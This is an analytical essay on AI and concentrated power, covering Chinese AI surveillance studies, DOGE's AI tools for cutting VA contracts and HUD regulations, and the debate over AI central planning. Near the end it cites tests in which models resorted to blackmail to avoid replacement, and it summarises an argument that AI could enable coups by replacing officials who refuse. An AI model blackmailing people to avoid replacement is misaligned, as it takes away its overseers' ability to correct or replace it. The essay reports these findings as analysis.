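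It is harder to tell whether the purchases work, because places with more unrest buy more. The study therefore tests whether the same weather leads to less unrest where the police already have more facial recognition. In a prefecture with an average stock of the technology, a one-unit rise in weather that favours unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation larger, the rise was about 0.69, a quarter less. More facial recognition and cameras together cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments buying more software.

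This second result is weaker than the first. In two of the four versions it is statistically significant only at the looser 10 per cent level, though the version with all the controls does better. The unrest data also come from news reports, so if police forces with better surveillance are also better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest will seem to fall when it hasn't. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have mostly left local unrest alone, and that their counts match those from outside sources. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 per cent of such contracts in Xinjiang, so it applies less well there than in the rest of China.

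The firms gained too. A firm produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, in the two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest. Many were for commercial customers, and the firm became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression thus helped to fund better technology, which could then make repression more effective. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

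### The autocrat's information problem

Rulers who punish criticism soon stop hearing it, and then they don't know which of their policies are failing or how angry people are. Some autocracies run secret opinion polls for this reason. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) argues that machine learning is more likely to make rulers' mistakes worse, even though it might seem to reveal what people think without letting them say it to each other.

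Suppose the police train a model on arrest records to find likely dissidents. If they have mostly arrested members of one minority, the model will flag more of that minority, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. This can happen in a democracy too, but there the victims can sue, protest or go to the press. In an autocracy the officials who could correct the model tend to share its bias. A good information system also doesn't help if officials are afraid to use it. China had built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Yet when Covid appeared, officials in Wuhan punished a doctor who raised the alarm, and they kept reporting no new cases until their political meetings were over.

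In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) admits that the article made plausible claims but did not test them. He describes a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, who used 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a real censorship model from a Chinese company. Because people on Weibo already censor themselves, the model's training data contained too little of what they might say in a crisis. Training it on more Weibo posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly.

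Yang's finding supports Farrell's side, but it also points to a remedy for the censors. Large language models may make that remedy easier to use, because their developers can train them on Chinese text from abroad. That would help censors recognise forbidden opinions, but it wouldn't show Beijing which officials were lying.

More recent work also tends to support Farrell. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that real threats to a government are rare. If one person in 10,000 is a threat and a model is 99 per cent accurate, it will catch 99 of the 100 threats in a population of a million and wrongly flag 9,999 other people. A stricter threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more threats. Having people check every alert creates a backlog, and China's rules for generative AI already require human review of politically sensitive functions. Anastasopoulos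 and Lian accept, however, that AI helps autocrats identify known individuals and filter predictable content.

They assume that false alarms harm the government. In Xinjiang the authorities accepted enormous numbers of them, and official documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Mistakes can even help to frighten a population, so a system that is bad at finding terrorists can still be good at keeping people obedient. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that part of the fear comes from not knowing "when you're not OK".

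For this reason *AI-tocracy* and *Spirals of Delusion* are less opposed than they look. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest over a few years, while Farrell and colleagues are concerned with policy errors that build up until they cause a crisis. China's Covid controls fit both accounts. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned the health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. That November, anger at the controls led to street protests in several cities despite the surveillance. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, and then detained some protesters.

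### A stronger autocracy or a new one

This evidence moderately supports the claim that AI strengthens an existing autocracy, at least against open protest. It doesn't test the claim that AI can turn an open society into an autocracy. The Communist Party had ruled China since 1949 and had used household registration and secret personal files long before facial recognition. Xinjiang had no independent court or free press that could have stopped the platform.

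Open societies have had much of the same technology. China's police took their model of "intelligence-led policing" from Britain, and American companies to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state, according to the Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025). Open societies differ from autocracies more in what people can do about surveillance than in the equipment used. In 2023 Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow metro's cameras had identified after a one-man protest, won his case at the European Court of Human Rights. Russia had already stopped recognising the court, so the ruling is more useful to people in countries that still recognise it.

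AI could still weaken such protections from within. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. A leader who needs fewer officers has fewer people who might refuse an unlawful order, which could help an elected leader stay in power illegally. Governments also find new uses for data once they have it. Officials in Xinjiang later used the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and data pooled in Washington could also be put to new uses.

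## United States: AI in the Department of Government Efficiency

The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, used AI in a democracy with independent courts and a free press, which Xinjiang lacked. President Donald Trump created it by executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to *Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, the order turned an existing technology office into the US DOGE Service and set up a temporary organisation that would close on 4 July 2026. It also required each agency to form a DOGE team of at least four people, generally including an engineer and a lawyer. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, led the effort until May 2025.

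DOGE's stated aim was to cut waste. Trump also gave it a part in "the deconstruction of the overbearing and burdensome administrative state" (quoted in E&E News, *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*). White House spokesman Davis Ingle told The Hill that voters had given Trump "a clear mandate" (statement reproduced in The WinePress, *DOGE Is Dead*, 2026).

A serious argument for this defence is that an election changes little if the unelected officials who manage contracts and draft rules can ignore the president's lawful instructions. People who share Weyl's worry about experts governing without the public could reasonably want a president to be able to overrule such officials. But Congress passes the laws and approves the spending, so the argument covers only lawful instructions.

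### The tool that marked contracts

In February 2025 another executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 hospitals for former members of the armed forces, had 76,000 of them. ProPublica (2025), a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code that DOGE used there and interviewed its programmer, Sahil Lavingia, who had no experience of government or health care. He started work on 17 March and wrote the tool the next day. It worked like this:

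1. The program took the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words.
2. It sent them to an OpenAI language model, with instructions to extract details such as the contract's number and total value.
3. It sent the same text again and asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could do without. The instructions were to spare direct patient care and to mark "soft services", diversity programmes and work that VA staff could do themselves.
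4. Lavingia gave VA employees the list, with the munchable contracts at the top.

The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were in a public database. Lavingia blamed a lack of time and an old model, the only kind the VA had under contract, and said VA staff later corrected the values.

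A better model would have fixed the arithmetic, but the instructions also didn't explain which services a hospital needs or which contracts federal law requires. In its analysis of the prompts, ProPublica found that the model had marked internet connections for VA offices because they were "multiple layers removed" from patient care. It also marked a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had failed to extract any details from that contract, and one reason in its output for marking the contract was the lack of evidence that it was essential.

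The tool had no stated objective to maximise, since it judged each contract separately. In practice, its makers measured improvement only by how many contracts it marked. Lavingia thought one passage was probably there because a colleague had said an earlier version was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that the only corrections for past errors were for cases where the model had marked too few contracts.

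The tool also did not account for what would replace a cancelled service. If a hospital pays a contractor $50,000 a year for maintenance and would have to pay an employee $90,000 to do the same work, cancelling the contract appears to save $50,000 a year but raises spending by $40,000. The model marked more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could do the work, but Lavingia acknowledged that a hiring freeze stopped the VA from hiring anyone to do it.

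The VA called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said contracting experts and senior staff checked every decision several times. Lavingia also said no contract ended without human review, and that he would never recommend simply following his code's output. The VA cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica found at least two dozen of them on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This doesn't prove the tool caused the cancellations. VA employees told reporters they could not see who made the final decisions.

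Lavingia published his code with Musk's approval, so outside experts could criticise the prompt line by line. Contractors also wrote to ask him why they might lose their work. He lost his job after giving a magazine interview about it.

### The tool that marked regulations

In July 2025 the Washington Post, in *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, reported on a second tool and a presentation describing it. The tool would examine about 200,000 federal regulations and identify those no longer required by law. The presentation estimated that 100,000 could be cut. According to the extract in Public Citizen's *WaPo*, the goal was to eliminate half of all federal regulatory mandates by January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration.

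DOGE had therefore set the proportion before the tool had examined most of the rules. According to the presentation, the tool had already made decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. These figures measured output. A HUD employee told the Post that the tool had misread the law in places.

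HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) contains DOGE documents, obtained by the legal group Democracy Forward, that show how the HUD version worked. The model received each section of a regulation with the statutes that authorised it. It assessed whether those statutes required the section, and recommended keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. A regulation can be lawful and useful without being required, because Congress often leaves the details to an agency.

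The documents list nine criteria for finding rules to cut. Several are legal, such as whether a rule goes beyond its statute. Others concern whether a rule impedes innovation or places undue burdens on small businesses. Only one mentions public benefits, and it covers whether private costs appear to outweigh them. The tool also counted the words it would eliminate, and DOGE promised that agencies would easily meet a requirement to cut ten rules for every new one. Counting words or rules doesn't measure how much a tenant loses when a safety rule is cut.

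HUD's staff could overrule the tool, but the form made it easier to agree. Its instructions called deletion "the default case", and an employee only had to select "agree" to accept one. Keeping a section that the tool had marked for deletion required a justification of three or four sentences, while deleting one that it had marked to keep required about one sentence.

The public could still have commented on most controversial deletions. The software would have grouped comments that made similar arguments, and officials would have chosen which arguments to use in the final rule. DOGE said the system would cut the time needed by 93 per cent. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a former Labor Department employee who called DOGE's estimate of how long people take to review comments "wildly incorrect", because the work often took weeks.

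Nobody outside the government knows whether HUD repealed any rules because of the tool. FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents or the official register of rules, and HUD's inventory of AI systems doesn't list the tool.

### Personal data and the courts

DOGE also sought access to personal records at many agencies. Its staff later testified that asking for high-level access was their "operating procedure", according to Government Executive's *Treasury missed security controls in giving DOGE system access, GAO finds* (2026). At the Treasury, one DOGE employee could view, copy and print data from three systems that handle most federal payments. Treasury staff also mistakenly gave the employee permission to change data in one of the systems for a short time, but the employee did not use it. Without approval, the same employee sent unencrypted information about foreign-aid payments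 to two DOGE colleagues at another agency. The Treasury found out only when it later examined the employee's laptop, partly because its security software was not set up to look for data going to other parts of the government.

Unions and retirees sued over DOGE's access to Social Security records, which include medical histories, immigration status and bank details. Judge Ellen Hollander halted the access in March 2025, and a few weeks later she told DOGE to delete the data it had taken. She found that the government had not explained why a handful of people needed nearly all the records. IBTimes UK's *DOGE Initiative Shuts Down* (2026) reports that on 6 June the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let DOGE resume access while the case continued. This emergency order did not decide whether the access was legal, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in her dissent that DOGE would have the data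 before any court could decide.

A case about federal employees' records shows how long such a decision can take. Between 20 January and 6 March 2025, 20 DOGE employees, some of whom were on other agencies' payrolls, gained access to systems at the government's personnel office. Judge Denise Cote blocked the access that June, although some DOGE staff could still use the systems until September. According to Stieber's *Clinton-Nominated Judge Says DOGE Illegally Accessed Data On Government Workers* (2026), she ruled in a final judgment on 20 October 2026 that the access had broken the Privacy Act. That was 21 months after the access began and more than three months after DOGE closed, and she was not sure that any remedy was still necessary.

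These cases show that DOGE had broad access and that at least one transfer between agencies was improper, but not that it built one merged database like Xinjiang's. GAO reported in September 2026 that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four agencies, but that the agencies would not provide enough information to determine how much the teams could do with them. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) adds that the VA refused even to list the systems. A whistleblower at the National Labor Relations Board says DOGE secretly extracted large amounts of data there in March 2025, and the board's inspector general is still investigating.

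### After the shutdown

The temporary organisation ended on schedule on 4 July 2026. It had claimed about $215 billion in savings, against Musk's original target of $2 trillion, according to People Matters' *After a year of federal workforce cuts, Elon Musk's DOGE shuts down* (2026). GAO found that $110 billion of the savings DOGE claimed from contracts, leases and grants were wrong or lacked supporting evidence. One $1.7 billion entry was for a Pentagon contract that nobody had cancelled or reduced, as CBS News' *DOGE's "wall of receipts" riddled with inaccuracies and unsubstantiated claims* (2026) reports.

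The wider US DOGE Service can continue, because the founding order set no end date for it. Several former staff members are working on America.gov, a planned website where a chatbot would help people renew passports and use other services, according to The New Republic's *DOGE Staffers—Including “Big Balls”—Are Back to Add AI to Government*. The VA has declined to say whether it will use the contract tool again. The work on regulations has continued. WIRED found that Scott Langmack, who worked on AI and regulations at HUD, now describes himself as executive director of deregulation AI at the White House budget office.

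### Officials who can refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. They reason that every ruler needs soldiers, civil servants and workers. A president who orders something illegal depends on many people to carry it out, and each of them can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If AI can do their jobs, the president no longer needs their consent. The danger is greatest if the AI systems are loyal to one leader rather than to the law.

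*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument about police and soldiers, who can refuse orders and whom a government can't risk antagonising too much.

This argument can conflict with the defence of DOGE. An official's power to refuse protects against illegal orders, but it can also frustrate a lawful policy that people voted for. Davidson and his colleagues are mainly concerned with illegal seizures of power, so a president could accept their argument and still expect civil servants to cancel wasteful contracts. But officials often have to act before a court has ruled on what is legal, as in the Social Security case.

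A senior Treasury official refused to give DOGE access to the payment systems and was eventually forced out, and DOGE got access anyway. AI played no part in overcoming the refusal. A leader who can replace an official with someone willing to do the job doesn't need a machine to do it. Refusal works better when many people refuse or when the law protects them from dismissal.

More than 260,000 federal employees left in 2025. By October 2026, 141,157 had accepted an offer to resign but stay on the payroll for some months, according to IBTimes UK's *GAO Audit Reveals DOGE Spent $235 Million Paying 3,000 Energy Department Workers* (2026). These figures aren't evidence that AI replaced officials who might have refused orders. Some agencies later reinstated staff because they couldn't do critical work without them, which suggests the government still depended on people.

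The contract tool fits the argument better. Lavingia said that nobody could have reviewed 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days, and he doubted it was possible even with code. But the tool let one engineer draw up a list of cuts without the cooperation of the people who knew what the contracts were for. Those people still had a say later, though sometimes a small one. Before the tool existed, an internal VA email limited them to 255 characters to explain why a contract was essential. Officials using the HUD form could also disagree, but doing so took more work. With both tools, officials could still refuse, but they had to defend a service or a rule against a decision that somebody had already drafted.

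Davidson's proposed remedy, which he described on a Future of Life Institute podcast, is to build AI systems that follow the law instead of a president's commands and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Such systems would be better than ones with a personal loyalty, but DOGE also presented the HUD tool as a way to enforce the law, with criteria drawn from a Supreme Court ruling and an executive order, and the tool still favoured deletion. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) points out that later officials can also learn what passes a standardised AI review and adjust their actions to suit.

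Courts and journalists could check an AI's reading of the law if they could see its instructions. DOGE boasted that the instructions for the HUD tool ran to more than 8,000 words. WIRED reports that when Democracy Forward requested records of HUD's use of AI, the department withheld more than 100 documents, describing some as "deliberative AI input". The exemption HUD cited protects candid discussion between officials, and John Davisson, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told WIRED that computers are not entitled to candour.

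## The proposal that AI could plan an economy

DOGE used AI to shrink the government, but in August 2026 Martin Sandbu, the European economics commentator of the Financial Times, suggested that AI could also let the state plan the economy. INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) reprints part of his column. Sandbu writes that nearly everyone expects AI to intensify capitalism, but that it might instead make workable the planned economy that many socialists dreamt of in the twentieth century. He imagines a super-AI with all the data that people's devices record about every transaction. The Property and Freedom Society (2026), a libertarian group, quotes him as saying that it "would surely bury Hayek". He thinks AI removes one of the strongest arguments against central planning.

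Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, had made a similar prediction about a decade earlier. In remarks that Conversable Economist quotes, he expected planned economies to grow over the next three decades because big data and AI would let people find the market's invisible hand and plan with it.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, considered the idea in a June 2023 column for Project Syndicate and called it a superficial critique of Hayek. Hayek cared about how an economy adapts to change and creates new information, as well as how it processes existing information. Acemoglu also argued that a planner with perfect information would still have too much power. His example is the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s. Weyl treats it as a failure of information, but Acemoglu says Stalin knew enough and used what he knew to take as much grain as possible, in which case a better computer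 would have helped him find more.

Acemoglu was more worried about private companies. Hayek relied on markets to spread decisions among many people, but a few large firms were developing AI, and much of humanity might get its information from the same model. Acemoglu therefore wanted regulation to keep the economy decentralised, although those who cite Hayek have usually opposed regulation.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

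In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a mathematical model to work out when AI would make central control more advantageous. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Either the headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one.

Everyone decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and they divide the proceeds afterwards. People put in more effort if they expect to keep more of what it earns, so ownership matters because it changes how much each person can expect to keep.

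The model divides the proceeds using the Shapley value. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when it joins the others, taken over every order in which the three parties could arrive. The managers can work together only through the headquarters, so a manager who arrives before the headquarters adds only what they can earn alone. This happens in half of the orders. In a sixth, the manager arrives when only the headquarters is there, and in the remaining third, the manager arrives last.

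When everybody is present, ownership makes no difference, because the group has both cafés anyway. The comparison depends on two numbers:

- λ is the gain from coordination. It multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort when the headquarters directs both cafés together, so a λ of 1.5 makes that effort worth 50 per cent more.
- α is local autonomy. It is the share of that value, without the coordination gain, that a manager who owned the café could still get without the headquarters.

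Call the value of a little more effort v, when one manager and the headquarters run one café. If the headquarters owns both cafés, the manager can expect λv/6 from the orders in which the two of them are alone together, and nothing from the orders in which the manager is alone, without a café. A manager who owns a café can expect v/6 + αv/2. The first is larger if

λ > 1 + 3α

The headquarters also has stronger incentives when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If α is 0.3, λ must exceed 1.9. If a manager can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. Central ownership can still be better below the threshold if the headquarters' own effort matters a lot.

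### Knowledge in the manager's head

The result changes if each café is useless without local knowledge that only its manager has and cannot pass on. Suppose the headquarters owns both cafés but reaches an agreement with only one manager. It then has the knowledge to run only one café, so the second adds nothing and that pairing no longer produces a gain from coordination.

The headquarters now has the same incentives whoever owns the cafés, but the managers have stronger incentives if they own them, because they could carry on alone if negotiations failed. Local ownership is therefore always better in this version of the model, however large λ is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal statement of Hayek's argument that the person on the spot should decide.

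AI can turn some of this knowledge into data. A model can learn from recordings of skilled workers or from sales records, and Walmart's central systems may now hold more information than a shopkeeper has about who likes peppermint ice cream. Once knowledge can be transferred, the headquarters can own both the knowledge and the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

AI could also give a café manager the headquarters' expertise in purchasing, which might make the manager less dependent on headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this, but expect the need for coordination to favour central control where cafés depend heavily on each other.

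### How much the centre can handle

Even if all the knowledge can move, the headquarters may be unable to use it. The full model has N managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The factor N/K appears because all N managers give up ownership but only K of them benefit from coordination. With two managers and K = 2, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

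Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.3. The first factor is then 10/K, and the second is 1 + 0.3 × 11/9, or about 1.37.

| Cafés the headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed | λ must exceed, if the other cafés carry on as usual |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The middle column gives the model's own result. Coordination has to make a manager's effort almost seven times as valuable if the headquarters can process only two cafés, but only about 40 per cent more valuable if it can process all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is raising K, because models can read hundreds of pages at once and search far larger collections for relevant facts.

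The last column relaxes an assumption that seems too harsh. The model assumes that a café the headquarters owns but can't process adds nothing when its manager and the headquarters work together, as if it had closed. A real chain would probably let the café keep running without coordination. The condition would then be λ > 1 + (N/K) × α(N + 1)/(N − 1), and processing capacity would matter much less.

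This could change the conclusion, because AI may raise α as well as K. A manager with good software for accounts, purchasing and contracts can do more alone. Suppose AI raises K from 5 to 10 and α from 0.3 to 0.8. The threshold then falls from 2.7 to 2.0 in the original model, which favours the centre, but rises from 1.7 to 2.0 under the milder assumption, which favours the managers.

The case for coordination also leaves out prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a headquarters needs only one link to each unit, whereas units that coordinate directly each need a link to every other unit. Ten cafés would need 10 links with a headquarters and 90 if they coordinated directly. But Hayek's tin users coordinated by watching the price of tin, without talking to one another, so prices can provide some of the coordination attributed to the headquarters in the model.

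### Evidence from American shops

In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields installed software that told each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its shops to its headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff decided what each shop would stock.

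Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the four largest firms' share of an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite studies finding that firms that invested heavily in information technology grew, mostly in sales rather than staff, and that heavy spending on software came before gains in market share.

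These figures fit the model, but they are weak evidence about AI. Nearly all the change happened before modern language models, and the decline of independent shops began before Walmart had its satellite network. Cheap imports and large suburban sites helped the big chains too. A chain can also grow nationally while giving its managers more freedom, so market share doesn't measure who makes the decisions. The Mrs. Fields case is closer to what the model predicts, but it is a single company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that researchers still need to test whether firms centralise decisions after adopting AI.

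Walmart's planners bought from suppliers who could refuse an offer and sold to shoppers who could go elsewhere. They had a stated objective, profit, and could see from the accounts whether a decision had lost money. A national planner would need a substitute for each of these.

### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss three forces that work against centralisation. One is that some knowledge may never become data, such as a sense of another person's mood, the right response to a very rare case, or an unusual taste. They expect this category to shrink as AI improves.

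Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, which replies to the proposal's supporters by name, relies more on the argument that some knowledge is tacit. Its example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong while a customer asks for more time to repay a loan. She couldn't list the cues, and whoever collected data to train an AI would have to decide in advance which cues to record. The article acknowledges that Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made tacit knowledge famous, used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, and that cars now drive themselves. It responds that reading people's intentions is a different kind of task. Some tasks may be different in this way, but that is a risky basis for an argument against planning, since AI has already learnt several skills that people thought it could not.

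The second force is distance. A trading computer near a stock exchange can react sooner than one far away, and a rover on Mars can't wait several minutes for instructions from Earth. An AI running an entire economy would therefore still make many decisions locally. Deciding locally saves time but gives people no way to refuse, because a rover acting alone still pursues an objective that somebody on Earth set.

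The third is that people may insist on human decisions, such as having a human judge pass sentence or a human pilot land a plane, even if a machine could do it as well. Laws on mergers, privacy and professional licences can also keep decisions separate. This is probably the most dependable of the three because it doesn't rely on AI being bad at anything, but it lasts only as long as voters and legislators want it to.

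### Where the planner's data would come from

Several replies to Sandbu argue that a planner would destroy the source of its own information. Boboc writes that markets create the inputs to economic calculation as well as collecting them. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* argues that Sandbu's AI would learn what people want from records of their transactions, but that those transactions would stop once the AI allocated the goods. According to *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* (2026), today's models learnt from data that markets produced. Without competitive bidding, the data would no longer show how much people valued the alternatives they gave up.

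In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) extend their criticism of Lange to AI, arguing that better computing can't replace the discoveries people make through competition. The economist Lynne Kiesling, in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, likewise calls data an incomplete substitute for knowledge, which includes interpretation and judgment. She also quotes the scholar Stephen Phelan's observation that people tell an AI what to care about. People also set the objective of any plan.

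The launch of the Walkman in 1979 is a good example of such a discovery. Cosmos Institute recounts that Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched it over his colleagues' objections. A perfect record of what people bought in 1978 would have contained no Walkman purchases.

Supporters of planning have two good replies. The first is that a planned economy can keep its shops. Cockshott and Cottrell propose paying people in labour certificates, which they could spend as they like, and having planners make more of whatever sells well. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, note that many proposals keep something like a market for consumer goods, and that Mises himself separated the question of what to produce from that of how to produce it. Planners would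 then still learn what people buy, and only the trade between firms in steel, machines and land would disappear.

The second reply is that planners can experiment, for instance by selling a new tape player in three cities. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), by the Dutch pension investor APG, accepts this but asks who would decide which ideas to test and which failures deserve another chance. Boettke, Candela and Truitt argue in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* that centralising such decisions leaves fewer people to recognise problems and solutions. A planner could make up for the smaller number of people by running a million copies of an AI to look for ideas, but copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, and an inventor whom they all rejected would have no other investor to try.

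American electricity markets already combine central computation with trade. As the blog Streetwise Professor explains, power companies submit offers for each place and time, sometimes for periods as short as five minutes. A central operator then uses an optimisation program to choose which power stations run. The blog compares this arrangement to Lange's scheme. The operator relies on data that the companies supply through their offers, and a company that misjudges its own costs can lose money.

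The objection therefore works well against an AI that replaces all trade, which seems to be what Sandbu has in mind, but less well against a planner who keeps some markets and uses their prices.

### Costs without owners

Saifedean Ammous, an economist in Mises's tradition, thinks the argument about knowledge misses the point. In his reply to Sandbu, which the Property and Freedom Society reproduces, he says that nobody can calculate profit and loss on capital that nobody owns, however much data a computer has. He contrasts Amazon, which can plan for hundreds of millions of people because it and everyone it deals with own property, with a minister in socialist Estonia, who could not plan for a tiny country because the minister owned nothing.

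Knowledge Problem quotes Boettke and Candela's more careful version of the argument, which is the point Mises made with his railway example. Without trade in machines and land, there are no prices to show what a project gives up by using them.

The claim that such costs don't exist without owners is too strong. In Kantorovich's furniture works, a sheet of plywood was worth 10 points because using it for one piece meant making less of another. That would have been true whoever owned the plywood. Dapprich and Greenwood argue that the Austrian economists therefore underestimate how much their case depends on the limits of computing, but describe the debate as open. A planner who computes shadow prices still has to know the available methods of production, and Hayek's followers say that firms find the efficient ones through competition.

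Ammous's argument is stronger as one about motives. Owners lose money when they get a figure wrong, whereas Soviet managers often gained from false figures. Yet Amazon's warehouse managers don't own their warehouses either. They work for people who do, and their results show up in accounts that use market prices. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Sinclair Davidson (2024) argues that planning inside a company works only because markets outside it supply those prices. He expects AI may lead companies to plan more, but not necessarily better.

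This also limits how far the café model applies. The model compares the total surplus under two kinds of ownership, which a real chain would measure in money. Boettke and colleagues point out that a firm finds its best size by comparing the cost of doing something itself with the cost of buying it from others, and that it needs prices to work out both. A chain that took over one more café could still check the result against its rivals, but it would have no outside prices to use if it took over the entire economy.

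### Firms with AI of their own

In *AI and Political Economy*, Robson and Tosi argue that an AI planning an economy would have to predict the AIs that companies and consumers use, while those AIs were trying to predict each other. They think this makes the task impossible.

Suppose planners cut every factory's request for steel by a fifth because they expect some padding. A factory that needs 100 tonnes then has to ask for 125 to get that much. Soviet managers had to guess how much to add. An AI could work out the amount precisely from the planners' past decisions, and do so again whenever they changed the rule. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise the related problem that machines may multiply the situations any plan has to cover.

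Calling AI planning "impossible" is an exaggeration. Trading programs already try to predict one another, and the markets they trade in still function. A planner would need to do only as well as a market facing the same uncertainty. The planner could also charge factories for steel, so that requesting more than they needed would cost them money. But this would reintroduce prices, and it would work only if the managers cared about their factory's money, which is Ammous's point about ownership.

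Planners could instead take control of every company's AI, or forbid companies to use any AI except the planners' own. That would make the economy easier to predict, because fewer people could act on their own plans. The argument that planning concentrates power is strongest here, since the planner would need the extra power to make the forecasts accurate.

Robson and Tosi also doubt that an AI would plan in the public's interest. They cite tests in which models resorted to blackmail 80 to 90 per cent of the time to avoid being replaced. A planner with that tendency would be dangerous even if its forecasts were excellent.

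### From economic power to political power

The café model contains no voters or government, so it can't show that economic centralisation leads to political centralisation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig base that claim on other studies. Large firms have more to spend on lobbying, and American policy seems to follow the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. AI companies also increasingly shape what people find when they search for information. In the longer run, AI might reduce the rewards for education, which could weaken democracy because educated people tend to participate in it more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this last effect an open question.

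They also say that whether centralisation becomes a political problem depends less on centralisation itself than on whether the powerful are accountable. Brynjolfsson sounded more alarmed in an email to the New York Times columnist Thomas Edsall, quoted in Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026). He wrote that, on the current path, the risk of extreme economic and political concentration "is very real". Hot Air, a conservative website, accepts that Russia or China might use AI this way but doubts that Silicon Valley would, because its leaders are not like Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping. That argument relies on the character of the people in charge, whereas Hayek wanted limits that would work whoever was in charge.

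The danger could arise even if no government sets out to plan. APG imagines a single AI company that controls much of a country's production and information and works closely with the government, and asks how different that would be from central planning. Today, a café manager who dislikes headquarters' plan can leave for a rival, and a customer can eat somewhere else. Leaving becomes less useful as the number of rivals falls. With one planner for the whole country, people would have to rely on elections, courts and legal exemptions instead.

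Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several remedies without endorsing them, including citizens' assemblies, the right to move personal data between companies, and funds that would share the profits from AI. Sandbu's planner would need especially strong controls on its data, because it would hold a record of every transaction. Police in Xinjiang investigated people for buying petrol for someone else's car or using too much electricity, and the planner's records would include both. A law could restrict the use of those records to economic planning, but it would protect people only if a court could enforce it against the planner.

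## Boston: the school timetable that was optimised and withdrawn

Nobody has built the planner that Sandbu imagines, but in 2017 Boston's school system used an optimiser to plan opening times for every public school in the city. Its officials did much of what pluralists recommend. They set several goals, compared the tradeoffs between them and, by their own account, spent 18 months consulting the public. Parents still rejected the new timetable, and the school system withdrew it 15 days after publishing it.

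### Why start times depend on bus routes

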